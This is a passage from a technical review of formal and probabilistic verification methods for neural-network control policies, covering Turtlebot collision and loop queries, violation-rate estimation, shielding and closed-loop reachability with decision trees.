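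Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call a method incomplete if it stops after computing the bounds and may return "unknown". A complete method keeps splitting until it reaches a result or runs out of time. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with network size. Amir and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier.

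### A collision query

One desired behaviour is that the robot does not move forward when an obstacle is straight ahead and it has room to turn. Let x₀ to x₆ be the lidar readings, so that x₃ is the one straight ahead. The inputs x₇ and x₈ are the direction and distance of the target, and y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. With all inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the query is:

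- P: x₃ is between 0.135 and 0.185, the other six lidar readings are between 0.2 and 1, x₇ is between 0 and 1, and x₈ is between 0.2 and 1.
- Q: y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂.

A lidar reading of 0.185 means the obstacle is 18.5 centimetres from the robot's centre, the shortest distance at which Amir and colleagues consider a forward step safe. No reading can be below 13.5 centimetres because of the robot's size. The limit of 20 centimetres on the other readings gives the robot room to turn, and the limit on x₈ means the robot has not yet reached its destination. A counterexample is a situation in which the robot would hit the obstacle within two steps.

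Two similar queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right by restricting x₂ or x₄ instead of x₃. The robot is too wide to pass an obstacle there.

### Endless turning

A robot that turns on the spot forever never hits anything, but it never reaches the target either. The other three properties rule out three ways in which this can happen:

- Alternating loop: the robot turns right, then left, and faces the same way as before.
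- Left cycle: the robot turns left 12 times, which is a full circle.
- Right cycle: the robot turns right 12 times.

Amir and colleagues treated the policies as deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same position and heading repeats the same turns forever. The queries cover only situations where the robot has room to move.

Checking several decisions in a row requires knowing how each action changes the next inputs. This is difficult without a map, so Amir and colleagues set the angle between neighbouring sensors equal to the angle of a turn. If the readings from left to right are l₁ to l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and its direction shifts by a twelfth of a circle. The query contains a copy of the network for each decision, so a 12-step cycle involves 384 hidden neurons instead of 32.

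### Two policies out of 780

Checking six properties for each of the 780 policies required 4,680 queries, each with a limit of 12 hours. Queries about collisions usually took seconds, those about alternating loops took minutes, and those about cycles took hours. The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm violated each property, with the number of queries without an answer in brackets.

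| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left cycle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right cycle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |
| At least one collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| At least one of the six | 260 | 260 | 258 |

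Of the 780 policies, 752 violated a collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. Tests on a physical Turtlebot confirmed that policies that had failed verification were flawed.

About 9.6% of all queries timed out, all of them cycle queries. About 29% of cycle queries timed out overall, and about half did for DDQN. DDQN policies may therefore have many more cycles than the table shows, but this could not change the final choice because every DDQN policy had already failed a collision query.

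More training did not always help. In 21 cases, a DDQN policy satisfied one of the cycle properties at one stage of training and violated it later. This happened 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. An engineer who keeps only the last version of each policy may therefore discard a better one.

The loop properties eliminated 26 of the 28 policies that had passed all three collision queries. Requiring these properties may be too strict if the engineer can repair a loop another way. For an alternating loop, a few lines of code could make the robot turn further in one direction, where the policy might choose to move forward. This would not help with a full cycle, because the policy never moves forward in any of the 12 directions.

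### Choosing the less cautious survivor

The two remaining policies passed all six queries. To distinguish them, Amir and colleagues calculated a "bravery" score for each from the shortest distance at which it still moves forward toward an obstacle straight ahead.

A binary search between 0.18 and 1 metre finds this distance. At each step, the verifier checks whether the policy ever moves forward with an obstacle that close. If it does, the search continues with shorter distances, and otherwise with longer ones. Each query halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to find the distance to within a centimetre. The score is 1 divided by the distance in metres.

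One survivor may move forward when the obstacle is slightly more than 0.42 metres away. The other never does so at less than 0.88 metres. Their scores are about 2.4 and 1.1. The full selection rule has two stages:

1. Keep only the policies that pass all the safety and loop queries.
2. Among those, choose the policy with the highest bravery score.

The rule selects the policy with the shorter distance. Amir and colleagues argue that this policy takes shorter routes and uses less energy. The sensors have a range of only 1 metre, so the more cautious policy moves toward almost nothing it can detect. It may make long detours or fail to reach a target close to a wall. Even the selected policy keeps a distance of more than twice the 18.5 centimetres that the collision query requires.

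Choosing the least cautious policy is the opposite of what the entropy criterion does, which is to select for a large safety margin. Extra distance takes more time, but it protects the robot from problems the proofs don't cover, such as inaccurate lidar or slipping wheels. A designer can allow for such problems in the first stage. For example, if the lidar may overestimate distances by 5 centimetres, the designer can raise the collision query's threshold from 18.5 to 23.5 centimetres.

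The bravery score also reflects only a policy's boldest behaviour. A policy scores 2.4 if it moves forward at 0.42 metres for just one combination of the other inputs, even if it usually keeps further away. Measured path lengths would compare efficiency more directly.

### Would an ordinary attack have found the same failures?

A gradient attack looks for unsafe inputs with less computation than formal verification. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of the unsafe action. Amir and colleagues ran a 40-step attack on each of the 780 collision queries per algorithm, starting from the middle of the allowed ranges.

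| | Violations found by the verifier | Violations found by the attack | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

The attack alone would have made DDQN appear much safer than Reinforce, although the verifier found almost the same number of violations for both. The attack found no violation in 919 queries, but 705 of them had one, so a policy that passes this attack is still more likely than not to be unsafe.

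However, this attack was fairly weak because it used only one starting point per query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers used 1,000 random restarts to look for violations. A stronger attack might have found many of the missing violations, but no attack can prove there are none. Several tools in the competition run an attack first and attempt a proof only if it fails.

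### What the proofs leave out

The collision queries are examples of step-wise verification, which checks a single decision, not how the environment responds. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write that such methods "cannot reason about closed-loop execution or long-horizon effects". For the braking car, proving that the policy brakes at 8 metres from the wall does not prove that the car will stop in time, since it may already be moving too fast. Proofs over many steps need a model of the environment in addition to the network.

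This matters less for the Turtlebot, which stops after each step and cannot hit anything by turning. If a policy never moved forward when the next step would cause a collision, it would never hit a fixed obstacle. But the three collision queries do not cover every such situation, because each one covers only cases where all the other sensors read at least 20 centimetres.

This condition can miss a collision with a flat wall straight ahead. Suppose the wall is 20 centimetres away, where the queries allow a forward step. After that step it is 15 centimetres away, and the two neighbouring sensors read 15/cos 30°, or about 17.3 centimetres. None of the queries covers these readings, so a policy could pass all three and still drive into the wall. The sensors can also miss a thin obstacle such as a chair leg, because neighbouring laser beams are almost 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 18.5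 centimetres. The loop queries cover only turns on the spot, so a policy that drove the robot round and round a pillar would pass them.

The proofs are also weaker than the queries as stated above. Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for moving forward beat the others by a minimum margin: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. They used these margins to compare the algorithms fairly, because each algorithm's scores have a different scale. Each margin is larger than the gap between the best and second-best scores in 75% of sampled decisions. But the robot moves forward whenever that action has the highest score, even if the gap is smaller than the margin. The two survivors may therefore still have collisions that the verifier did not count. An engineer should repeat the queries for the survivors with a margin of zero, which would take little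 time for the collision properties.

The verification also simplifies by treating every policy as deterministic. Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions at random, and the results apply only if the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. A policy that kept its randomness might escape from a loop, but it might also occasionally take an unsafe action that never scores highest.

Finally, a policy fails verification if it has even one counterexample, whether unsafe inputs are common or extremely rare. Measuring the share of unsafe inputs would distinguish these cases.

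### When every policy fails

Stricter queries or a harder task may leave no policy that passes verification. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 PPO policies for each of two navigation tasks. In Particle World, where an agent crosses a two-dimensional area with obstacles, none of the best five policies collided in 100 test runs. The verifier still found a counterexample for each of them, and no policy was safe for all inputs.

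Corsi and colleagues therefore used verification to decide where a policy needs a shield. A shield that checks every action prevents collisions, but it made the Particle World policies 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of their actions. Their method runs it only where the policy has not been proved safe:

1. Divide the inputs into regions and use samples to label each one as probably safe or unsafe.
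2. Use Marabou to check the regions labelled safe, and relabel any that contain a counterexample.
3. Merge the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. There were about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, too many to search quickly at every step.
4. If it saves time, describe the merged regions with a compact logical formula. Corsi and colleagues left this step out of their speed tests because it was slightly slower.
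5. While the policy runs, use the shield only in the unsafe regions.

Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, but this only causes unnecessary checks. The formal verification in step 2 took roughly 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy.

| | Full shield | Shield in unsafe regions only | Share of time the shield was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, five policies | 31 to 40 times slower | 13 to 22 times slower | 29% to 45% |
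| Mapless navigation, five policies | 4.4 to 4.8 times slower | 1.5 to 3.6 times slower | 1% to 62% |

These results suggest that another way to choose a policy is to prefer the one that needs the shield switched on least often. In the mapless navigation task, three of the five policies needed it on less than 4% of the time, while the other two needed it on more than half the time. Ranking policies by how often the shield corrects their actions would give a different order. In Particle World, the policy with the fewest corrections, 5.3% of actions, needed the shield on for the largest share of the time. Its actions were usually safe, but the method could prove this for fewer of the situations the policy encountered.

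The mapless navigation results have no formal guarantee, because Corsi and colleagues skipped step 2 there to save time and relied on sampling. The method also shares the main weakness of the Turtlebot study, since an engineer still has to write down every property. If the list is incomplete, a shield built from it still allows the accidents that were left out.

### What newer verifiers can handle

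Amir and colleagues used 16 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 64 in earlier work on the same task, to make verification faster. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the same compromise. It gives a Turtlebot 20 lidar readings and continuous control of its speed, but limits the hidden layers to 26 neurons so that its verification tool can analyse them.

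The annual verification competition shows that verifiers can handle much larger networks when each query concerns a single decision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, won in 2026. It can process tens of thousands of parts of the input range at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

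The competition benchmark closest to the Turtlebot study is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. This suggests that the Turtlebot's 12-step cycle queries may now be manageable, since they have 384 hidden neurons, although they have more inputs. The competition's query language can also now express queries that use the same network several times, as the cycle queries do.

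Results for much larger networks are harder to compare. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but these concern changes to the pixels of particular images, whereas a collision query for a robot covers almost every combination of sensor readings. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be difficult, the best tool resolved only 63% of queries. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use for wide networks by 34% to 39% by dividing the weights between two graphics processors, but other data used in complete verification still took up most of the memory. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, transformer networks and teams of agents among the unsolved problems.

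Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply a checkable proof when they report that no counterexample exists. An engineer who selects a policy based on such a report should confirm it with a second, independent verifier.

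## Measuring the share of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely

The verifier's yes-or-no answers do not show how common unsafe inputs are in each of the 778 Turtlebot policies that failed.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, proposed measuring how much of the input region the violations take up. If P is the set of inputs that a property covers and Γ is the part of P on which the policy picks an unsafe action, then

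violation rate = size of Γ / size of P.

The safe rate is the share of inputs on which the policy acts safely. This share is measured by volume, or by the number of points if the inputs are rounded to a fixed number of decimals.

Corsi and colleagues meant these rates to distinguish policies that earn similar rewards. When they trained a simulated Turtlebot to navigate, the safe rate fell after many successful epochs, although the success rate stayed high. They noticed that the robot was learning shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles. The safe rate was also high at the very start of training, when the robot hardly moved, so the safe rate is useful only for comparing policies that can do the task.

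### Splitting the input region

To find the violation rate, a program divides the inputs into regions where the policy's behaviour is uniform:

1. Calculate bounds on the score of each action over the whole region.
2. If the bounds show that the unsafe action never has the highest score, mark the region safe. If they show that it always does, mark the region unsafe.
3. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the first two steps for each part.
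4. Stop when the undecided parts are small enough, and add up the volume of the unsafe parts.

In an invented example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and must not move forward. Two inputs can vary between 0 and 1: x is high when the target is near, and y is high when the target is straight ahead. The policy moves forward whenever x + y is above 1.5, so the unsafe inputs form a triangle with an area of 0.125 in one corner of the unit square. The table shows the results when the program cuts every undecided square into four.

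| Round | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% and 18.8% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 9.4% and 15.6% |
| 4 | 85.9% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% and 14.1% |

A second policy that moves forward only when x + y is above 1.99 has a violation rate of 0.005%, which is 2,500 times lower. A verifier would report a counterexample for both policies.

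Each round halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided squares. With 17 inputs, halving the undecided volume this way would multiply the number of undecided boxes by about 65,000.

Bounds that are too loose leave more regions undecided. In one test by Corsi and colleagues, an output varied by only 0.0091, but its guaranteed bounds were 11 apart. They instead ran the network on a few random inputs from each region and used the lowest and highest outputs as estimated bounds. With 20 inputs, the estimated range was 0.0063. They call the method semi-formal because such estimates can miss a violation. On the ACAS Xu networks, its safe rate was within one percentage point of a formal tool's, and it ran several times faster.

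### Why counting is harder than finding one violation

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) counts violations exactly by using a verifier to check whether each region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If a region contains both, the method splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half. For a tiny network with two input values, each rounded to two decimals, the method found 8,951 violations among 10,201 possible inputs, a violation rate of 87.7%.

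Even finding one violation is NP-hard, though a violation is quick to check once found. Nobody knows a quick way to check a claimed total number of violations. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof turns a formula into a network with exactly one violation for each solution, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count solutions.

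Exact counting is slow even on small networks. With two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, it took more than three hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

CountingProVe is an approximate method that estimates the number of violations without counting over the whole region. It repeatedly cuts the region so that about half of a sample of violations falls on each side, then keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining part is small enough for an exact count, and multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives an estimate of the total. Each violation has a one-half chance of being kept at each cut, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven.

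The method divides each of t estimates by 2^β and takes the smallest result as a lower limit. The chance that this limit is too high is at most 2^(−βt), which is 0.8% for the β = 0.02 and t = 350 used in the experiments. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, the method returned a range of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes.

### Boxes that are safe with a stated confidence

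A violation rate does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a method that returns a list of boxes, each of which is almost entirely safe. A box is a set of ranges, one for each input variable. The method runs the network on n random inputs from a box. If all of them are safe, it adds the box to the list, and if all are unsafe, it marks the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, unless the box is already too small.

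If less than a fraction R of a box were safe, the chance that n random inputs would all be safe is below Rⁿ. So when all n are safe, at least a fraction R of the box's volume is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. The experiments used R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, for which Rⁿ is about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that this conclusion is wrong for any of them is at most about 1 in 4,000.

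Marzari and colleagues checked this on a network with two inputs, for which exact counting is possible. In 0.3 seconds, ε-ProVe returned 252 boxes covering 31.07% of the inputs, compared with an exact safe rate of 31.72%. Only two of the boxes contained any violations, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%, and together they covered less than 0.002% of the inputs. The paper compares these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but that seems to be a slip, since R = 99.5% allows violations in up to 0.5% of a box, about ten times the higher rate.

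Ranking policies by the size of their safe boxes can still mislead. The next table compares two ACAS Xu networks on a property that 34 of the 45 networks violate. The property concerns a network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Method | Network 2.1 | Network 2.8 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe: range for the violation rate | 0.45% to 5.01% | 1.77% to 4.68% | about 4 hours |
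| ε-ProVe: share of inputs outside the safe boxes | 2.53% | 2.48% | 27 and 9 seconds |
| Violations among a million random inputs | 0.75% | 1.94% | about half a second |

The ranges from CountingProVe overlap, so they do not show which network is safer. ε-ProVe rates network 2.8 as slightly safer, but only because it left more safe inputs of network 2.1 outside its boxes. Random sampling shows that network 2.1 has far fewer violations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points for a million samples. Random sampling is the fastest and most accurate of the three methods for ranking policies by violation rate. ε-ProVe's boxes are useful for finding where a policy is safe, and only a formal verifier can prove that the violation rate is exactly zero.

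### Boats with similar success and different violation rates

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, measured violation rates for a small autonomous boat in a simulator with moving waves. The boat has 15 lidar readings and has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Three properties describe sensible behaviour:

- With an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right.
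- With an obstacle close on the right, go straight or turn left.
- With obstacles close on both sides, go straight.

They trained policies with two algorithms: PER, which chooses among seven steering actions, and PEPPO, a variant of PPO that sets the power of each motor. Both reached success rates of about 95%. For each algorithm, the table shows the average violation rates of the most successful policies from the three best random seeds. The last column is the mean of the rates for the three properties, which is how Corsi and colleagues combined properties in 2020.

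| | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Obstacles on both sides | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER, seed 1 | 9.3% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| PER, seed 2 | 5.3% | 4.1% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| PER, seed 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| PEPPO, seed 1 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| PEPPO, seed 2 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| PEPPO, seed 3 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Among the PER policies, seed 3 is the clear choice because it has the lowest violation rate on every property. Success rates alone would not have shown this. Comparing the two algorithms is less reliable, because the formal versions of the first two properties require PEPPO to turn away from the obstacle but also allow PER to go straight.

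The means can hide important differences between policies. Seeds 1 and 3 of PEPPO have the same mean, but seed 1 does worse than seed 3 between two obstacles and better with an obstacle on the right. If a mistake in a narrow passage is more likely to wreck the boat, seed 3 is the better choice. An engineer can account for these differences by setting a separate limit for each property or by comparing policies on the most dangerous property first.

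Marchesini and colleagues also suggest that a shield could check every decision against the list of violating regions. Searching the whole list took less than 0.09 seconds, which is fast enough because the boat makes ten decisions a second.

### Volume and frequency

The main objection to the violation rate is that it weights inputs by volume, while a robot meets some inputs constantly and others never. The policy that moves forward when x + y is above 1.5 has a violation rate of 12.5%. Suppose that in use x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy then acts unsafely on about 0.02% of the inputs it meets. If the means are 0.8 instead, because the target is usually near and ahead, the policy acts unsafely on about 76%.

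In their 2020 paper, Corsi and colleagues accept that the rates "do not measure the true probability" of a violation during normal operation, and offer them as a way to compare policies with equally good rewards. This is a reasonable defence, but they add that the rate is usually an upper or lower bound on the true probability, and Marchesini and colleagues call it an upper bound. The example shows that it need not be an upper bound, since 76% is far above 12.5%.

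In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested whether violations matter in practice, using navigation policies for a newer Turtlebot. Five policies trained with PPO had violation rates between 0.8% and 2.8% and collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary test runs. When the robot started close to inputs that violated a property, the same policies collided in 17% to 23% of runs.

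The danger at those starts was specific to each policy. When the researchers started the other four policies near the first policy's violating inputs, those policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, so the starts were not difficult for every policy. Testing a policy near another policy's violations therefore provides little evidence about its safety.

The experiment gives weaker support for using the violation rate to rank policies. Among four policies trained with another algorithm, TD3, those with higher violation rates collided more often near their violating inputs, from 12% of runs at a violation rate of 1.0% to 34% at 6.5%. The five PPO policies showed no such pattern. The policy with a violation rate of 1.4% collided most often and the one with 1.9% least often. The frequency of collisions in ordinary runs hardly varied in either group, so these tests were too small to show whether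 the violation rate predicts it.

Corsi and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to have higher violation rates. On the navigation task, the average rose from 1.69% with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% with six layers of 256, though each average covers only four policies. All these policies had passed the same performance threshold, so an engineer choosing between two that perform equally well has some reason to try the smaller one first.

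### Fewer boxes and better weights

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that lead to it. *PREMAP* (2024) approximates preimages with regions that provably contain only inputs leading to the given output. An engineer can use these regions to prove that a policy meets a required threshold, such as picking a safe action on at least 90% of the input volume.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives up that certainty to get a shorter list. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate those inside the preimage from those outside. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that appear pure and tests them again with new random inputs, using the same Rⁿ rule as ε-ProVe.

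On a task in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation, the goal was to cover 90% of a preimage:

| Method | Boxes | Share of the preimage covered | Wrong inputs in the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

Without the second test, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes, and the share of wrong inputs rose to 3.4%. A short list of boxes is easier for engineers to inspect and faster for a shield to search. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar group of decision trees to find regions where a learned safety function is wrong, then trains the function further on samples from those regions. These methods still measure boxes by volume, so they don't change how the violation rate weights inputs.

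*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures sets of inputs by their probability instead of their volume. The engineer supplies a normal distribution for the inputs, and the method divides the inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is a guaranteed upper limit. The method always splits the most probable undecided box next, so it spends little time on inputs that almost never occur.

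This answers the objection about volume if the engineer knows the distribution. A normal distribution around one situation describes sensor noise well, but not everything a robot meets during a day's work. As Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey, a policy also influences which states it encounters. Two policies for the same robot may therefore need different distributions. An engineer would have to estimate each from trial runs, which may miss the rare inputs that verification is meant to find.

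Choosing inputs is even harder for policies with memory, because their actions also depend on an internal state built up from earlier observations. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise internal states that can arise from a real sequence of observations, and estimates violations only over those states. When the paper instead sampled internal states uniformly, the violation rates were much higher, because most of the sampled states never occur in use.

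Even a correctly weighted rate describes single decisions and does not show how often whole runs end in failure.

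## Proving safety from whole regions of start states

Closed-loop verification checks whole runs of a policy in a model of its environment. A proof holds for every start state in a region, including those that nobody has simulated. Engineers can rank policies by the share of the start region they can prove safe, or by the number of steps the proof covers.

The usual procedure works with boxes of states:

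1. Take a box of start states, which is a range for each state variable.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in the box.
3. Use the model to bound the states that can follow. These bounds form the next box.
4. If the next box contains a failure state, stop without a proof. Otherwise return to step 2 with that box.

Each box is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't. If no box contains a failure state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed, called the horizon. If a box does contain a failure state, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also show how to extend the proof beyond the horizon. If the next set of boxes lies inside the current set, the system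 can never leave the current set.

### How a safe policy can fail the proof

In an invented example, x is a robot's position in metres, measured from the centre of a corridor with walls at −2 and 2. At each step the policy chooses the move u = −0.5x, and the new position is x + u. This halves the robot's distance from the centre, so the robot is safe from any start between −1 and 1.

| Step | True positions | Computed bounds |
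|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |

The bounds widen because the program treats position and move as separate ranges. At the first step it combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the policy makes that move only at x = −1. By step 2 the bounds reach past the walls and the proof fails.

Splitting the start box fixes this. From the right half, 0 to 1, the move is between −0.5 and 0, so the next position is between −0.5 and 1. The left half leads to positions between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges lie inside the original box, so the robot is safe forever. But the number of boxes grows quickly with more state variables, just as it does with more network inputs. Halving every side of a box with twelve variables gives 4,096 boxes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) therefore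 uses a few simulations to find the side whose two halves lead to actions that differ the most, and splits that one.

Another remedy is to track how the move depends on the position. In the example, x − 0.5x = 0.5x gives the exact answer without any splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a verifier called CLIPPER that carries such relations across many steps as linear bounds and can split the states at later steps as well as at the start.

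Small errors can ruin a proof if they recur often enough. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied a simulated car that uses camera images to brake for an obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. After each step, their verification program rounded its bounds on the car's possible states up to whole cells. A car that was far away and almost stationary could drift slightly into the next cell, so the program had to include that whole cell. The bounds moved forward one cell per step until they reached the obstacle, and the program could not prove any cell safe. It proved 384 cells safe when it rounded only after every second step, and 2,669 when it rounded only after every third.

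### Adapting decision trees with VESPA

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) reduces the looseness by using decision trees as policies, because they are easy to bound. A decision tree makes a series of yes-or-no checks, each comparing one state variable with a threshold, and every path through the checks ends in one action. The program can split a box along these thresholds and find the exact action for each piece, so it only has to bound the next states.

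König and colleagues test this on two standard tasks, with a different score for each:

- In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. It fails if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart goes too far from the centre. The score is the number of steps, up to 200, that the verifier proves safe from the whole start box.
- In MountainCarContinuous, a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. König and colleagues divide the start positions into 16,384 equal intervals. The score is the share of intervals from which the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps.

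MountainCar has no failure states, so "safe" there means meeting a deadline. A single bad corner of the start box can end the CartPole proof early, whereas a bad start in MountainCar removes only the intervals that contain it from the score.

When a proof fails, VESPA uses the failure to retrain the tree:

1. Trace the failing states backwards, by 10 steps in CartPole and all 200 in MountainCar. In the failing states themselves it would be too late to recover.
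2. Retrain the tree with PPO, starting half of the episodes from the traced regions and half from ordinary starts.
3. Verify the changed tree and decide whether to keep it.

In CartPole, VESPA replaces the current tree with a changed one if the verifier proves the changed tree safe for at least as many steps. In MountainCar, the changed tree must have a full proof or a strictly higher share of proved intervals. Neither rule uses return. If the changed tree fails the rule, VESPA discards it and retrains the current tree with a different random seed.

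The table shows averages over 48 runs for CartPole and 60 for MountainCar. The last column gives results for the same loop without the traced regions, so all retraining episodes began from ordinary start states.

| | Before | After VESPA | After retraining from ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
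| MountainCar, intervals proved safe | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar, return | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| MountainCar, runs with a full proof | 0 | 53 | 46 |

The traced regions mainly saved time in CartPole. VESPA reached an average of 85 proved steps after two rounds, while the loop without traced regions needed ten rounds. The final figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps.

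The fall in CartPole's return points to a problem with the acceptance rule. The policy earns 1 for each step until it fails, up to 500, so a lower return means runs fail sooner. On average, the adapted trees have longer proofs but keep the pole up for less time. König and colleagues suggest this is because retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. Also requiring a minimum return would have rejected the worst of these trees.

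Return alone would also have been a poor guide. König and colleagues tried to verify six other CartPole policies with returns of at least 490, but proved none of them safe for 200 steps. They proved one safe for only 27 steps. Another failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

### Testing how loose the bounds are

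A region without a proof may contain a real failure, or the bounds may be too wide. To find out which, König and colleagues took the six distinct MountainCar trees from before adaptation, divided the starts into 1,024 regions and simulated 1,024 episodes from each region. The verifier had failed to prove 2,737 regions across the six trees. In 2,698 of them, or 98.6%, at least one episode missed the goal, so no valid proof was possible. Overly wide bounds could have prevented a proof only in the other 39. No tree had more than 18 of these, which is 1.8 percentage points of its score.

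This is good evidence that the rise from 55.7% to 99.6% is a real improvement, but it can't show whether smaller differences, such as the one between 99.6% and 99.2%, are real. The test also covered only the original trees, with larger regions than in the main experiment.

CartPole's score is more sensitive to looseness. At each step the computed box is typically at most 0.02% too wide, but if it extends slightly past one of the tree's thresholds, the program must follow an extra piece with a different action. König and colleagues split the part of the start box that led to the first failure into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier then proved every smaller box safe beyond the step where the original proof had failed. The number of proved steps therefore depends partly on how finely the verifier divides the start states.

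### What the score depends on

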